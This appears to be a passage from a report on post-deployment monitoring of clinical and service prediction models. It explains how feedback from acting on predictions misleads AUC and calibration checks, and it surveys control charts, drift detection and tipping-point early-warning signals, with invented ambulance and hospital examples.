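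If the treatment worked even better, the high-risk group would end up safer than the low-risk group and the AUC would drop below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect using a published model with an AUC of 0.86. They altered its test records as if staff had treated more of the patients it flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUC fell to 0.24, although the model's predictions stayed the same. No real treatment works that well, so a hospital would see a smaller drop.

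### Harm that raises the AUC

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit most.

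With invented figures, suppose there are 100 patients in each group:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumours: survivors | Fast-growing tumours: survivors | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUC is the probability that the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen survivor and a randomly chosen patient who died. It ranks them correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, and a pair with the same type of tumour counts as half. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of survivors have slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who die have fast-growing ones, so the AUC is 0.6 × 0.6 plus half of 0.48 (the share of tied pairs), or 0.60. After the change, the shares are 75% and 67%, and the AUC is 0.50 plus half of 0.42, or 0.71.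 The AUC rises because the twenty additional deaths make tumour type a better guide to who survives.

The general result of van Amsterdam and colleagues rests on a simple set-up with one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, one yes-or-no outcome, and one feature that divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models harm patients even though the models' AUC stays the same or rises.

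Only one group's treatment changes in this set-up, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. Someone who knows what the model predicts and what doctors did before can therefore work out whether using the model did harm:

| What the model predicts | What doctors did before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
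| A good outcome, such as survival | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as kidney injury | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as kidney injury | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the kidney example in the last. A rising AUC is a good sign in two rows and a bad sign in the other two, so readers need the history to interpret it.

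A high AUC before launch doesn't protect against harm, because the conditions for harm don't depend on it. van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments with a range of treatment effects. Harmful cases appeared without extreme effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They cite small-cell lung cancer as a real example of doctors treating patients with a poor outlook less aggressively, since prognostic scores help doctors avoid treatment they expect to be futile. The researchers don't show that this practice has harmed anyone.

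### A model that stays calibrated

The radiotherapy centre would have found the problem if it had checked calibration. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Unlike the AUC, calibration also shows whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted. The radiotherapy patients are doing worse, while patients in the kidney example do better, with 15% injured against a prediction of 40%.

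In the same simple set-up, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after doctors start using it, then either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the group where it changed. The predictions are the same in both periods, so if the outcomes match them both times, the outcomes haven't changed. A hospital that required a model to stay calibrated would therefore be selecting models that don't improve survival, even if that was their purpose.

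This applies to models meant to change the outcome they predict. A forecast of how many patients will need beds can stay calibrated and be very useful, because opening a ward doesn't change how many people fall ill.

### How far the result reaches

Before they bought a model, most hospitals treated some patients and not others. Suppose that doctors used to treat half of each group, chosen without regard to prognosis, and that 60% of one group and 40% of the other survived. With the model, they treat all of the first group and none of the second. In hospital A, where the treatment helps the second group more, survival moves to 65% and 30%. In hospital B, where it helps the first group more, survival moves to 70% and 35%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 in both hospitals, but overall survival falls from 50% to 47.5% in hospital A and rises to 52.5% in hospital B. Here the change in AUC can't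 show whether the model did harm, even to someone who knows how patients were treated before.

The calibration result can also fail when there are more than two kinds of patient. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, and a new treatment policy raises the chance to 60% for half of them and lowers it to 20% for the rest. Forty still survive, so the model remains calibrated even though the policy changes every patient's chance of survival.

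So the table is of limited practical use, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous features and mixed treatment histories to future work. They recommend it only for checking afterwards whether a hospital did harm by using a model it hadn't properly evaluated. Their warning about the AUC applies more widely than the table, because if the AUC can mislead in the simplest possible case, a hospital in a more complicated situation has no reason to trust it. They criticise FDA and European Medicines Agency guidance for focusing on predictive performance, and want hospitals to track treatment decisions and patients' outcomes instead. Because outcomes can also change for unrelated reasons, they still prefer a trial that randomises which caregivers see the model.

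### How a control chart works

A modest decline can also go unnoticed in monthly figures for a long time because of ordinary variation. Factories deal with this by adding up small deviations on a control chart. A common type is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark patients who are unlikely to be readmitted within 30 days, and requires that at least 90% of them stay out of hospital for that time. Each marked patient who comes back adds 0.9 to a running total, and each who stays away subtracts 0.1. If 10% come back, the total stays level on average. If 20% come back, it rises by an average of 0.1 per patient. The hospital charts the largest total it can get by starting the sum at any earlier patient, so last year's good results can't offset this month's bad ones. An alarm sounds when the charted total crosses the control limit.

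Lowering the chart's limit gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. Over 4,000 patients, a fixed limit of about 37 keeps the chance of a false alarm near 10%. If the readmission rate doubles from 10% to 20%, a chart that starts from zero takes about 370 patients to reach that limit, and by then 74 marked patients have been readmitted instead of 37.

### Three things to chart

A CUSUM chart on its own does nothing about feedback, because it will add up misleading figures as readily as good ones. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, a group that includes FDA scientists, worked out what to put on the chart when clinicians act on the predictions. Their example is also a readmission model. For each patient it gives two risks, one if the hospital schedules a follow-up appointment after five days and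 one if it doesn't, and the clinician then chooses. They compared three standards that the hospital could monitor:

- The average predictive values stay above set levels. The positive predictive value is the share of patients predicted to return who do return, and the negative predictive value is the share predicted to stay away who do stay away.
- The predictive values also stay above set levels within each of several groups of patients that the hospital names in advance.
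- The predicted risks are not too extreme for any group of patients. A prediction of 90% fails if the true risk is 70%, and a prediction of 10% fails if the true risk is 30%.

Average predictive values are the easiest to explain to a hospital board, but a decline in a small group barely changes them. The calibration standard is the strictest and therefore the most sensitive, but its alarms are the hardest to interpret, because either a single very small group or a model that was badly calibrated from the start can trigger one.

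### Reweighting by the chance of treatment

All three standards concern what would happen under a given choice, but the records show what happened to each patient under only one choice. Suppose the model predicts that 200 patients will be readmitted if they get no follow-up. Half of them are frail. Without follow-up, 60 of the 100 frail patients and 30 of the 100 others would be readmitted, so the model's actual positive predictive value is 45%. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 90 of the frail patients and 50 of the others. Of the patients left without follow-up, 6 of the 10 frail patients and 15 of the 50 others are readmitted. The observed positive predictive value is therefore 21 out of 60, or 35%, which understates the model's accuracy.

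Reweighting corrects this by weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of being in the records. Frail patients had a one in ten chance of getting no follow-up, so each one in the records counts as ten. The others had a one in two chance, so each counts as two. The corrected figure is (60 + 30) ÷ 200, or 45%.

But the result now depends heavily on ten people, and one more readmission among them would change it by five percentage points. If clinicians had arranged follow-up for every frail patient, there would be nobody to reweight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often use strict cutoffs, such as giving extra support to everyone above a certain score, which makes reweighting impossible. Clinicians are also likely to follow a model more closely the more they trust it, which makes the problem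 worse.

The hospital could choose the follow-up by weighted lottery, which gives every patient a known chance of each option. Otherwise, it has to estimate those chances from clinicians' past behaviour, in a study completed before monitoring begins, and assume that the records contain every reason for the choice. If a nurse arranged follow-up because a patient seemed confused but didn't record the reason, the correction would be wrong and the hospital couldn't tell from the data.

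The calibration standard needs no reweighting, because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received. If a lottery did not assign the options, the standard still depends on the assumption about recorded reasons.

### What the simulation found

Feng and colleagues compared the charts in 12 simulated settings. In each, the relationship between patients' features and their risk changed suddenly at the 500th patient. The settings varied in whether the change affected patients with or without follow-up, whether it affected everyone, a group the hospital had named in advance or a group it had only partly identified, and whether risks moved by 10 or 20 percentage points. The researchers set the control limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

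A naive chart, which used the observed predictive values without correction, performed inconsistently. It gave the fastest alarm when the change affected everyone, but partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. A hospital using such a chart couldn't tell whether an alarm reflected a new change or only the effect of clinicians using the model.

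Among the corrected charts, the calibration chart was consistently the best at detecting the change, and its lead tended to grow when the change was small or confined to few patients. Randomising the follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without. Clinicians in the simulation chose no follow-up more often than randomisation did, so randomising left fewer of those patients to learn from. Randomising made little difference to the calibration chart, and Feng and colleagues concluded that charting calibration on unrandomised data was a reasonable choice for this model.

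That conclusion seems right for a hospital that records treatment well, but two features of the simulation favoured it. First, every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50%, which made the old predictions too extreme, and the calibration chart is designed to detect exactly that fault. The chart would miss a change in which patients with a predicted risk of 30% began returning only 10% of the time. Second, the simulated clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their choices.

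### Charting only the untreated patients

A simpler design leaves out everyone who got the extra treatment, because the model may have changed their outcomes. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), showed that this can work if the hospital charts calibration instead of an overall figure such as the AUC. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, which distorts an overall figure. It doesn't distort a comparison among patients with the same predicted risk, as long as either clinicians' choices depend only on recorded information or any distortion from unrecorded information stays the same over time.

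The design is slow to detect changes among the highest-risk patients, where detection matters most. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left hardly any of those patients on the chart. When the true risk changed mainly among the highest-risk patients, the alarm therefore came much later than it did with clinicians who were more sceptical of the model. When risks changed at both ends of the scale, clinicians' trust in the model made little difference to when the alarm came.

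The researchers also tried their chart on a real calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Estimating what would have happened

The charts reveal that something has changed but not how accurate the model now is. Ansari and colleagues make this criticism of both of Feng's designs and propose to calculate the missing figure directly. Their method starts from an estimate of how much the treatment reduces the outcome, and uses it to add back the events that staff prevented:

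corrected positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients with an alert)

In the kidney example, using the model cut the injury rate among all 200 patients from 25% to 12.5%, an effect of −0.125. Half the patients had an alert, so the correction adds 0.125 ÷ 0.5, or 25 percentage points, to the observed positive predictive value of 15%. This gives 40%, the value before anyone acted on the alerts. The negative predictive value needs no correction if staff respond only to alerts, because care is then unchanged for patients without one.

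The method recovered the true figures in simulations with a million patients, including one where a second new test was also changing treatment. It works only for yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient. The harder requirement is a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect, which again depends on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others. A hospital with such an estimate already knows whether the treatment helps, which is more important than the model's accuracy.

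A hospital that has run a randomised trial can avoid this bias by measuring the model's AUC among patients who did not receive the intervention, because their outcomes show what happens when nobody acts. Chen and colleagues studied how to use the treated patients as well. Averaging the AUC from the two groups can lead a hospital to pick the wrong model, because the average is unfairly low for a model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated patients to resemble untreated patients. In their tests, this picked the better model more often than using the untreated group alone.

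The figures from a trial go out of date, though. To keep them current, a hospital could maintain a permanent hold-out group whose care never depends on the prediction, but Fybish and Susnjak note that this is difficult for models that predict death or readmission. Ansari and colleagues write that once staff rely on the warnings, patients without a warning may get less attention than they would have before the model existed.

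### The case for simpler checks

All these methods require known outcomes. A drift check compares only inputs, testing whether this week's patients or records differ from those the model was trained on. It requires no assumptions about how treatment affects outcomes and can run within hours.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the best evidence that such checks are worth having. The study followed four unchanged models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. For the model that warned of deteriorating patients, the AUC was 0.82 before launch, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A team that watched only the AUC would have seen almost no sign of a problem in the first six months.

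Missing and late data accompanied the loss of calibration and often preceded it. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the gaps were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Changes in patients' demographics had little to do with the loss of calibration. A computer can count missing fields as soon as the model runs, whereas confirmed diagnoses for one of the other models took two to eight weeks to arrive.

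These are associations from one organisation, and the analysis didn't measure what treatment patients received. We would also expect the calibration slope to fall if staff were successfully treating the highest-risk patients, so some of what Kopanitsa calls degradation could be a sign that the models are working.

Data can also drift without a clear drop in accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 appeared, and showed that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. How well the drift checks worked depended heavily on the number of images. Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test for changed data and for lost performance separately.

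Small numbers of cases also cause false alarms. A popular measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band with the share in the original data. In simulated 30-day runs, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found frequent false alarms from the PSI with fewer than about 200 cases at a time. By a rough calculation, with ten equal bands and the common alarm level of 0.1, an unchanged input sets off an alarm on about a third of days with 100 patients a day, and on about 2% of days with 200. False alarms also increase with the number of inputs, as they do with the number of measures in a trial. A hospital can compensate by requiring stronger evidence of change in each input before an alarm, but it will then miss more real changes.

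### What drift checks can't show

Drift has many causes, and Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that ordinary detectors can't show whether the model is one of them. A more serious limit is that a settled feedback loop produces no drift. In the invented ambulance service, the forecast matches the log every week, so a drift check would raise no alert for years.

If the dispatchers finally moved the spare ambulance to Millbrook, the log would show 88 calls in Eastgate and 96 in Millbrook, instead of 96 and 88. The forecast would then be off by eight calls in each area, and this error would set off the first alarm in the same week that Millbrook got its ambulance.

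Newer methods are designed to ignore harmless drift. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes, and when it raises an alarm, it distinguishes a change in the kind of cases from a change in how features relate to outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests continuously for shifts that cause an excessive loss of performance. Both are improvements for a model that nobody acts on, but "harmful" here means harmful to the model's accuracy. When the invented hospital halved its kidney injuries, it changed how features relate to outcomes and made the model much less accurate, so this definition would class the improvement as a harmful shift.

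### Choosing a chart and reading its alarm

A service can choose what to monitor by considering what it would do if an alarm went off. A count of missing inputs is enough if it would repair a data feed, but if it would stop using the model, it needs a chart that shows something about the people it serves.

| What to chart | Data it needs | What an alarm shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
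| Missing or late inputs | Computer logs | The model isn't getting the data it was built for | Whether the predictions are any worse |
| Drift in the inputs | Inputs from a few hundred cases at a time | The cases or the records have changed | Whether the change matters, and what caused it |
| Calibration, by treatment received | Outcomes, treatments and the reasons for them | Predicted risks no longer fit patients who got that treatment | Whether patients are better or worse off overall |
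| Predictive values, reweighted | The same, plus each patient's chance of treatment | The model has fallen below the agreed standard | Which patients it is failing, unless the hospital charts groups separately |
| Outcomes and treatment rates | Outcomes for everyone, and ideally a comparison group | People are faring worse, or staff are acting differently | Whether the model is the cause |

For most hospital models, a sensible minimum would be to report missing inputs, calibration by treatment received, and patients' outcomes alongside treatment rates. The plain AUC can still be reported, as long as nobody decides whether to keep or withdraw a model based on it alone. All of this depends on recording who got which treatment, which a hospital can't reconstruct later.

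The ambulance service needs a different method, because its log omits emergencies that no crew reached. It could subtract logged calls from the hospitals' counts and chart the difference. The total across Eastgate and Millbrook is 16 a week whichever district the vehicle waits in, so moving it between them would not cause a false alarm. Separate charts for the two districts would show which one was underserved.

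An alarm means that the records no longer fit the chosen standard and that chance alone would rarely produce such a misfit, but it doesn't identify the cause. Staff can first look for broken inputs, which are quick to check, and then see whether treatment changed at about the same time. If it did, they can find out whether patients did better or worse than predicted. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, since the readmission chart needed 370 patients to detect a doubling of the error rate.

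Retraining the model is a tempting response to an alarm, but it can also delay or prevent one. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, continual retraining delayed the alarm after a large change by a median of 80 patients, and more than half the runs with a small change produced no alarm. They count this as a success when retraining has repaired the model. At the radiotherapy centre, retraining would perpetuate the harm, as in the ECMO example. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the calibration chart would stop raising alarms, and doctors would keep withholding radiotherapy from patients it could have saved.

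## Watching the wider service for early signs

A chart of a model's accuracy covers only the cases the model predicts. Suppose the invented ambulance service keeps borrowing a crew from a third district to cover Millbrook. Patients there wait longer, but a chart of the Millbrook forecast's accuracy won't show it. To find effects like this, the service has to measure its own work and its neighbours' work, using records that would exist even without a model.

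### Six things to measure

The table lists six measures for the invented service. For each one, the last column gives an everyday cause that could produce the same change, which staff should rule out before blaming the forecast.

| Measure | Data source | Comparison | Cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work displaced to neighbours | Hours each crew spends outside its own district | Weeks when the forecast moved the spare vehicle, and weeks when it didn't | A closed road or a crew off sick |
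| Queues | Arrival and handover times at each hospital | A similar hospital that doesn't use the forecast | Flu or a heatwave |
| Spare capacity | The fewest free crews and beds at any moment each day | The same weekday in earlier months | Holidays or unfilled jobs |
| Overrides | What the forecast favoured and what the dispatcher did | How often staff disagree with a forecast they can't see | Easier decisions that week |
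| Decisions that follow the forecast | Archived forecasts and vehicle positions | Weeks when the order of the districts changed, and weeks when it didn't | News that reached both the dispatcher and the model, such as a festival |
| Hospitals moving together | Weekly patient counts at each hospital | Similar hospitals that don't use the forecast | Weather or infections they share |

A hospital should count hours by occupation as well as by ward, because displaced work is easy to miss when it passes from one occupation to another. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that a tool may shift work from physicians to nurses, pharmacists or care managers without anyone acknowledging it.

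A fall in spare capacity can give earlier warning than a growing queue. Suppose a hospital has one bay where crews hand over patients, each handover takes 20 minutes on average, and arrivals and handover times vary at random. By the standard queueing formula, a crew waits an average of 13 minutes to begin handover when the bay is busy 40% of the time, 30 minutes at 60%, 80 minutes at 80%, and more than six hours at 95%. A manager might put a 30-minute wait down to a bad week, but by then the bay has lost a third of the free time it had when the wait was 13 minutes.

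An override rate means little on its own, because staff often make the same choice as the model even when they can't see it. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers departed from the model's choice 27 percentage points less often when they could see it. A gap like this is a better measure of the model's influence. If overrides became rarer over a year, staff might have found the model reliable or stopped checking it.

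The fifth measure is the closest to the feedback strength k, which depends partly on how strongly decisions follow the forecast. Suppose the forecast changes the order of Eastgate and Millbrook in ten weeks of the year, and dispatchers move the spare vehicle in eight of those weeks (80%) and in six of the other 42 (14%). If that gap widened from year to year, it would suggest that dispatchers were relying on the forecast more.

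For the last measure, the region can chart the variance of the hospitals' total weekly patient count divided by the sum of their separate variances. Suppose each of four hospitals has a weekly count with a standard deviation of 10. If the counts are unrelated, their total has a standard deviation of 20 and the ratio is 1. If they rise and fall together, the total has a standard deviation of 40 and the ratio is 4. A rise towards 4 means that the hospitals are losing their ability to help one another, whatever the cause.

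### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

A model's output can change a hospital's workload abruptly when the patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, between November 2019 and April 2020. The hospitals belonged to four health systems. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the weeks by each hospital's first COVID-19 case. These are daily figures for all 24 hospitals together:

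| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting 21 days after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The alert threshold was 6 throughout. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to a change in patients, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Cancellations alone can't account for the increase, because even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would make a share of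 only 14%.

The choice of measure affects how early staff notice a change. In the eight weeks before the first case, the number of daily alerts ranged from 863 to 983. A week after the first case, the number was still in that range, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen above its earlier level. A hospital that charted only the number of alerts would have seen the change a week later than one that charted the share.

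Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to such alerts.

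Wong and colleagues didn't assess the model's accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, though an earlier test gives reason to doubt it. In that test, at one large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalisations, as Abdelqader and colleagues recount. But even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time. The study also isn't evidence of a feedback loop, since the pandemic changed the alerts and not the other way round. Someone who saw alerts climbing in many hospitals at once could easily have blamed the hospitals' shared model.

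### Slower recovery before a tipping point

The six measures show strain that has already begun. Some researchers hope to detect when a system is approaching a tipping point, where a small further change makes it shift abruptly to a different state. A 2009 review in *Nature* by Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to a wide audience. *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dakos's doctoral thesis (2011), includes a version of that review.

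As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, even though it still settles in nearly the same state. Researchers call this critical slowing down. A ball in a valley behaves similarly, taking longer to roll back after a nudge as the valley becomes shallower. Small shocks hit real systems all the time, so the slowing can be seen without disturbing the system on purpose. When recovery is slow, the effects of one shock are still present when the next one comes, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely and the fluctuations usually grow.

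Suppose that in Fernhill, the invented rural district, an independent shock pushes the forecast away from its settling point every week:

next week's distance from the settling point = k × this week's distance + new shock

The correlation between successive weeks then equals k. If V is the long-run variance of the forecast and S is the variance of the shocks, then V = k²V + S, which gives V = S ÷ (1 − k²). The feedback therefore multiplies the variance by 1 ÷ (1 − k²).

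| k, and the correlation between successive weeks | Variance multiplied by | Weeks until a shock falls below a tenth of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 22 |

Variance responds late and has barely doubled when k reaches 0.7. Correlation rises more steadily, but estimating it takes a lot of data. When k is 0.3, a year of weekly logs from one district gives an estimate with a 95% range of about ±0.26. If k doubled to 0.6 the following year, the office would miss the change about half the time.

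A self-defeating loop follows the same formula with a negative k. When k is −0.8, the variance is 2.78 times that of the shocks, but the correlation between successive weeks is −0.8. An office that looked only for rising correlation would miss a district whose swings were about to start growing.

### Persistent demand leaves the same pattern

Suppose nobody uses the Fernhill forecast, so k is zero, but during a flu season 90% of one week's excess emergencies carry over to the next. The log then has a correlation of 0.9 between successive weeks and 5.26 times the variance of the weekly shocks. Strong feedback without flu would produce the same two values.

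A service would probably have both feedback and demand that carries over from week to week. If k is 0.3 and half of any excess demand carries over, the correlation between successive weeks is (0.3 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.70. An office that mistook this correlation for k would think feedback turns a lasting rise of ten calls into a rise of 33, when the true figure is about 14.

If the hospitals' count of Fernhill's emergencies lingers as much as the log's count does, demand is the likely explanation. If only the log's count lingers, the forecast is probably affecting which calls crews reach. This comparison fails when a forecast changes how many people need help, as with the team whose visits prevent falls. The office would then need the random changes described earlier.

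Steady growth can also produce a false warning. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple patterns of growth and decline, each with two kinds of random noise. None of them could reach a tipping point, yet both variance and correlation rose in 11 of the 24 cases. Subtracting the trend before the analysis removed every false signal. The planning office should also subtract the trend before it analyses a district with a new housing estate, although this won't remove the carry-over from one week to the next during a flu season.

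### How often the warnings are right

The theory has some experimental support. Dakos cites controlled experiments in which lasers and nerve cells showed critical slowing down. Dakos also cites records of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, each of which followed a rise in correlation. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed two decades of such work and found that most early warnings had performed well in most of the case studies.

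That record is less reassuring than it seems, because researchers usually study systems that they already know collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that a stable system occasionally collapses by chance, after a run of shocks in one direction. The run itself looks like rising correlation and variance, so someone who studies only collapses will find the warning pattern repeatedly, even if none of the systems was approaching a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack add that journals rarely publish studies that find no signal.

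Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured the error rates directly. They used a simulated population, an experiment that pushed water fleas towards a crash, and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then generated 500 series from each model. This is how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two:

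| Data | Crashes detected if 5% of stable series raise an alarm | Stable series that raise an alarm if 90% of crashes are to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

In the last two rows, variance did little better than a random alarm. Comparing how well the two fitted models explained the data worked better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of crashes with 5% false alarms. But that method assumes a particular kind of tipping point, and the test series came from the same models, so the test favoured it.

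A test on real data was also discouraging. Shallow lakes are the textbook example of tipping points. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that approached a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best method was right 71% of the time on yearly data, but the uncertainty range was 47% to 87%, so it may have been no better than chance. The classic method, which tracks one series through a moving window, was right only 29% of the time on the same data.

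### Tests on power grids

Electricity grids suit these methods better, because modern grid sensors take 30 readings a second, while the ambulance office gets one a week. In *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) analysed about ten minutes of grid frequency data from before the blackout of August 10, 1996, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America. They digitised printed charts, subtracted slow trends and measured correlation and variance in two-minute windows. Both rose as the blackout approached. A formula they had fitted to simulations of a small grid would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid broke apart.

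Three minutes' notice can be useful on a grid. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that power swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about seventy seconds that day. The swings came every four seconds, and each was roughly a quarter larger than the last, similar to the growth at Fernhill when k was −1.2. Several western operators still have standing procedures for such swings, including switching in extra lines. An ambulance service, however, would need weeks of notice to change a rota.

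The 1996 result comes from a single event, and ten minutes of data from just before a blackout can't show how often the formula would raise an alarm on an ordinary day. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues say operators would have to calibrate an alarm on their own historical data. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) used a different statistical method and found anomalies in the grid frequency just before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, but it has a similar weakness because its example covers only the hour of the blackout.

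Whether a service sees early signs also depends on what it measures and where. In three small simulated grids, *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that correlation rose early enough to be useful in only a few of the quantities measured. The variance of voltage where customers draw power was more dependable. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) found that some points on a grid showed no clear early sign. A service with one badly placed indicator could therefore miss warning of a collapse that other indicators would have revealed.

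### Failures that give no warning

Slower recovery can warn of a tipping point only when the system approaches it gradually. If a train crash sends 80 people to one hospital, staff could not have predicted it from last month's queues. Sudden software failures like Cloudflare's and chance runs of bad weeks also come without this warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) concludes that slowing down does not precede every abrupt shift and that it occurs in some systems without one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that recovery can even speed up before certain transitions, so variance and correlation fall.

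In Fernhill, k is 0.9 before the volunteer first-aiders join. If k has been at that level for months, correlation and variance are high but steady, so a chart meant to detect a rise in them shows nothing. When the volunteers push k past 1, the forecast begins to climb within a week. The office would get more warning by asking who plans to use the page next month.

Thresholds are also a problem, because the theory assumes that a system responds smoothly. Protective relays at a power plant do nothing until the voltage reaches their limit, and then they disconnect the plant. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports that each plant that disconnected in April 2025 had been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss raised the voltage at its neighbours' relays. The spare vehicle also moves only when a threshold is reached, so the Eastgate and Millbrook logs show immediate recovery from small shocks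 and look healthy even while Millbrook is underserved.

### Six measures, checked every week

Suppose the invented service checks its six measures weekly, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its 312 checks a year will produce about 16 false alarms. If the measures vary independently, 26% of weeks will have at least one. If a real problem occurs every two years, there will be about 31 false alarms for each real one, and staff may well have stopped investigating alarms by the time it occurs.

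To cut false alarms to one a year, the service would have to lower the chance of one at each check to about 0.3%. A measure would then have to move about three standard deviations from normal to raise an alarm, instead of two, so smaller problems would go unnoticed for longer. The service could instead keep the 5% chance and act only when two measures raise an alarm in the same week. If the measures were independent, this would happen by chance in fewer than two weeks a year. But queues and spare capacity are related, so one week of flu could set off both. The service would also never act on a harmful change that affected only overrides.

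Checking each district separately produces many more false alarms. Tracking six measures in 40 districts means 240 checks a week, which would produce 12 false alarms on average at the 5% level. A sensible compromise is to check the regional figures every week and look at single districts only after a regional alarm or a complaint, although a problem confined to one district, such as Millbrook, could then take longer to find.

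Correlation and variance need extra care because the office calculates them over a moving window. With a window of a year, this week's figure shares 51 of its 52 weeks with last week's, so a chance rise lasts for months and looks like a trend. Boettiger and Hastings note that the usual test for a trend treats such figures as independent and, given enough data, will give a significant result whether or not there is a warning signal. In one of their simulations of a stable system, the trend in correlation scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is an unbroken rise.

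## Limiting the model's influence and disconnecting it safely

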